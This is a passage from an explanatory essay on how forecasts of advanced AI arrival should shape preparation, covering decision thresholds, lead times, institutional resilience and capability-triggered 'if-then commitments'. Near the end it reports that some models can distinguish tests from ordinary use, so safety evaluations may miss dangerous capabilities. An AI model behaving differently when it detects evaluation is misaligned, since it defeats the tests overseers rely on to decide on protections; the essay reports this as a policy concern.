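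80,000 Hours compares the situation to an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode. Nobody should board it just because the other 70% disagree. The comparison works because missing a flight is a minor loss compared with dying. It is less helpful when preparing would be almost as bad as the harm it might prevent.

An unstable forecast is not always reason enough to prepare. Suppose a forecast has swung between 5% and 70%, and a user has no idea which figure is right. Averaging the two gives 37.5%, which justifies any preparation with a threshold of 10% but not one with a threshold of 50%. If the forecast had swung between 1% and 9%, the average would be 5%, too low for either.

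Earlier forecast dates can also weaken the case for slow preparations. If the chance of HLMI within ten years is 25%, spread evenly, about 13 of those percentage points fall in the first five years. A preparation that takes five years to complete can help only with the remaining 12, which barely passes a 10% threshold. If the ten-year chance were 17%, only 8 points would remain, and the preparation would fall below the threshold. It would also fall below if the ten-year chance stayed at 25% but forecasters moved enough of it into the first five years. The money would then be better spent on something faster.

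In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for reforming institutions and making society more resilient, measures that do not depend on a forecast date. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. If AI finds new drugs faster, for example, clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find better ways to test drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

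Some evidence supports their view of the pace. According to Bengio and colleagues, medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often needs another three to five years before widespread use. But coding assistants spread among software developers within one to four years, and people can misuse AI before institutions change. The UN panel reports that advanced AI models helped Mozilla fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. An attacker with the same models could have exploited such bugs immediately. That strengthens the case for resilience, but defenders may have little time to build it.

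Institutional reforms will also take years if organisations change slowly, which is a reason to start now whatever the forecast. The forecast date still affects which reforms should come first. Kapoor and colleagues also take timing into account by planning regular tests of whether AI can carry out open-ended AI research, partly to get early warning of rapid self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced.

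The two sides agree on more than their views on dates suggest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also favours investments that are useful in every scenario, such as safety research and better ways to evaluate AI. The forecast matters most for expensive measures that are worthwhile only if advanced AI comes soon, such as a long pause in development. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can give society valuable time, but they criticise people who make slowing AI the main way to keep society safe.

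Governments and companies can make some of these measures depend on what AI can do instead of on a forecast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes "if-then commitments", which are promises to put protections in place if a test finds a dangerous capability. Until that happens, they require little. They don't help with problems that people must solve well in advance, such as agreeing on how to share power while nobody knows who will gain it from AGI. The tests can also miss a dangerous capability, because some models can now distinguish tests from ordinary use.

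A commitment of this kind has to leave enough time to act. Suppose the protections take a year to build and the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months. That length will grow eightfold in the year, so the trigger has to be at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If the length doubles every seven months, the trigger can be at about a third.
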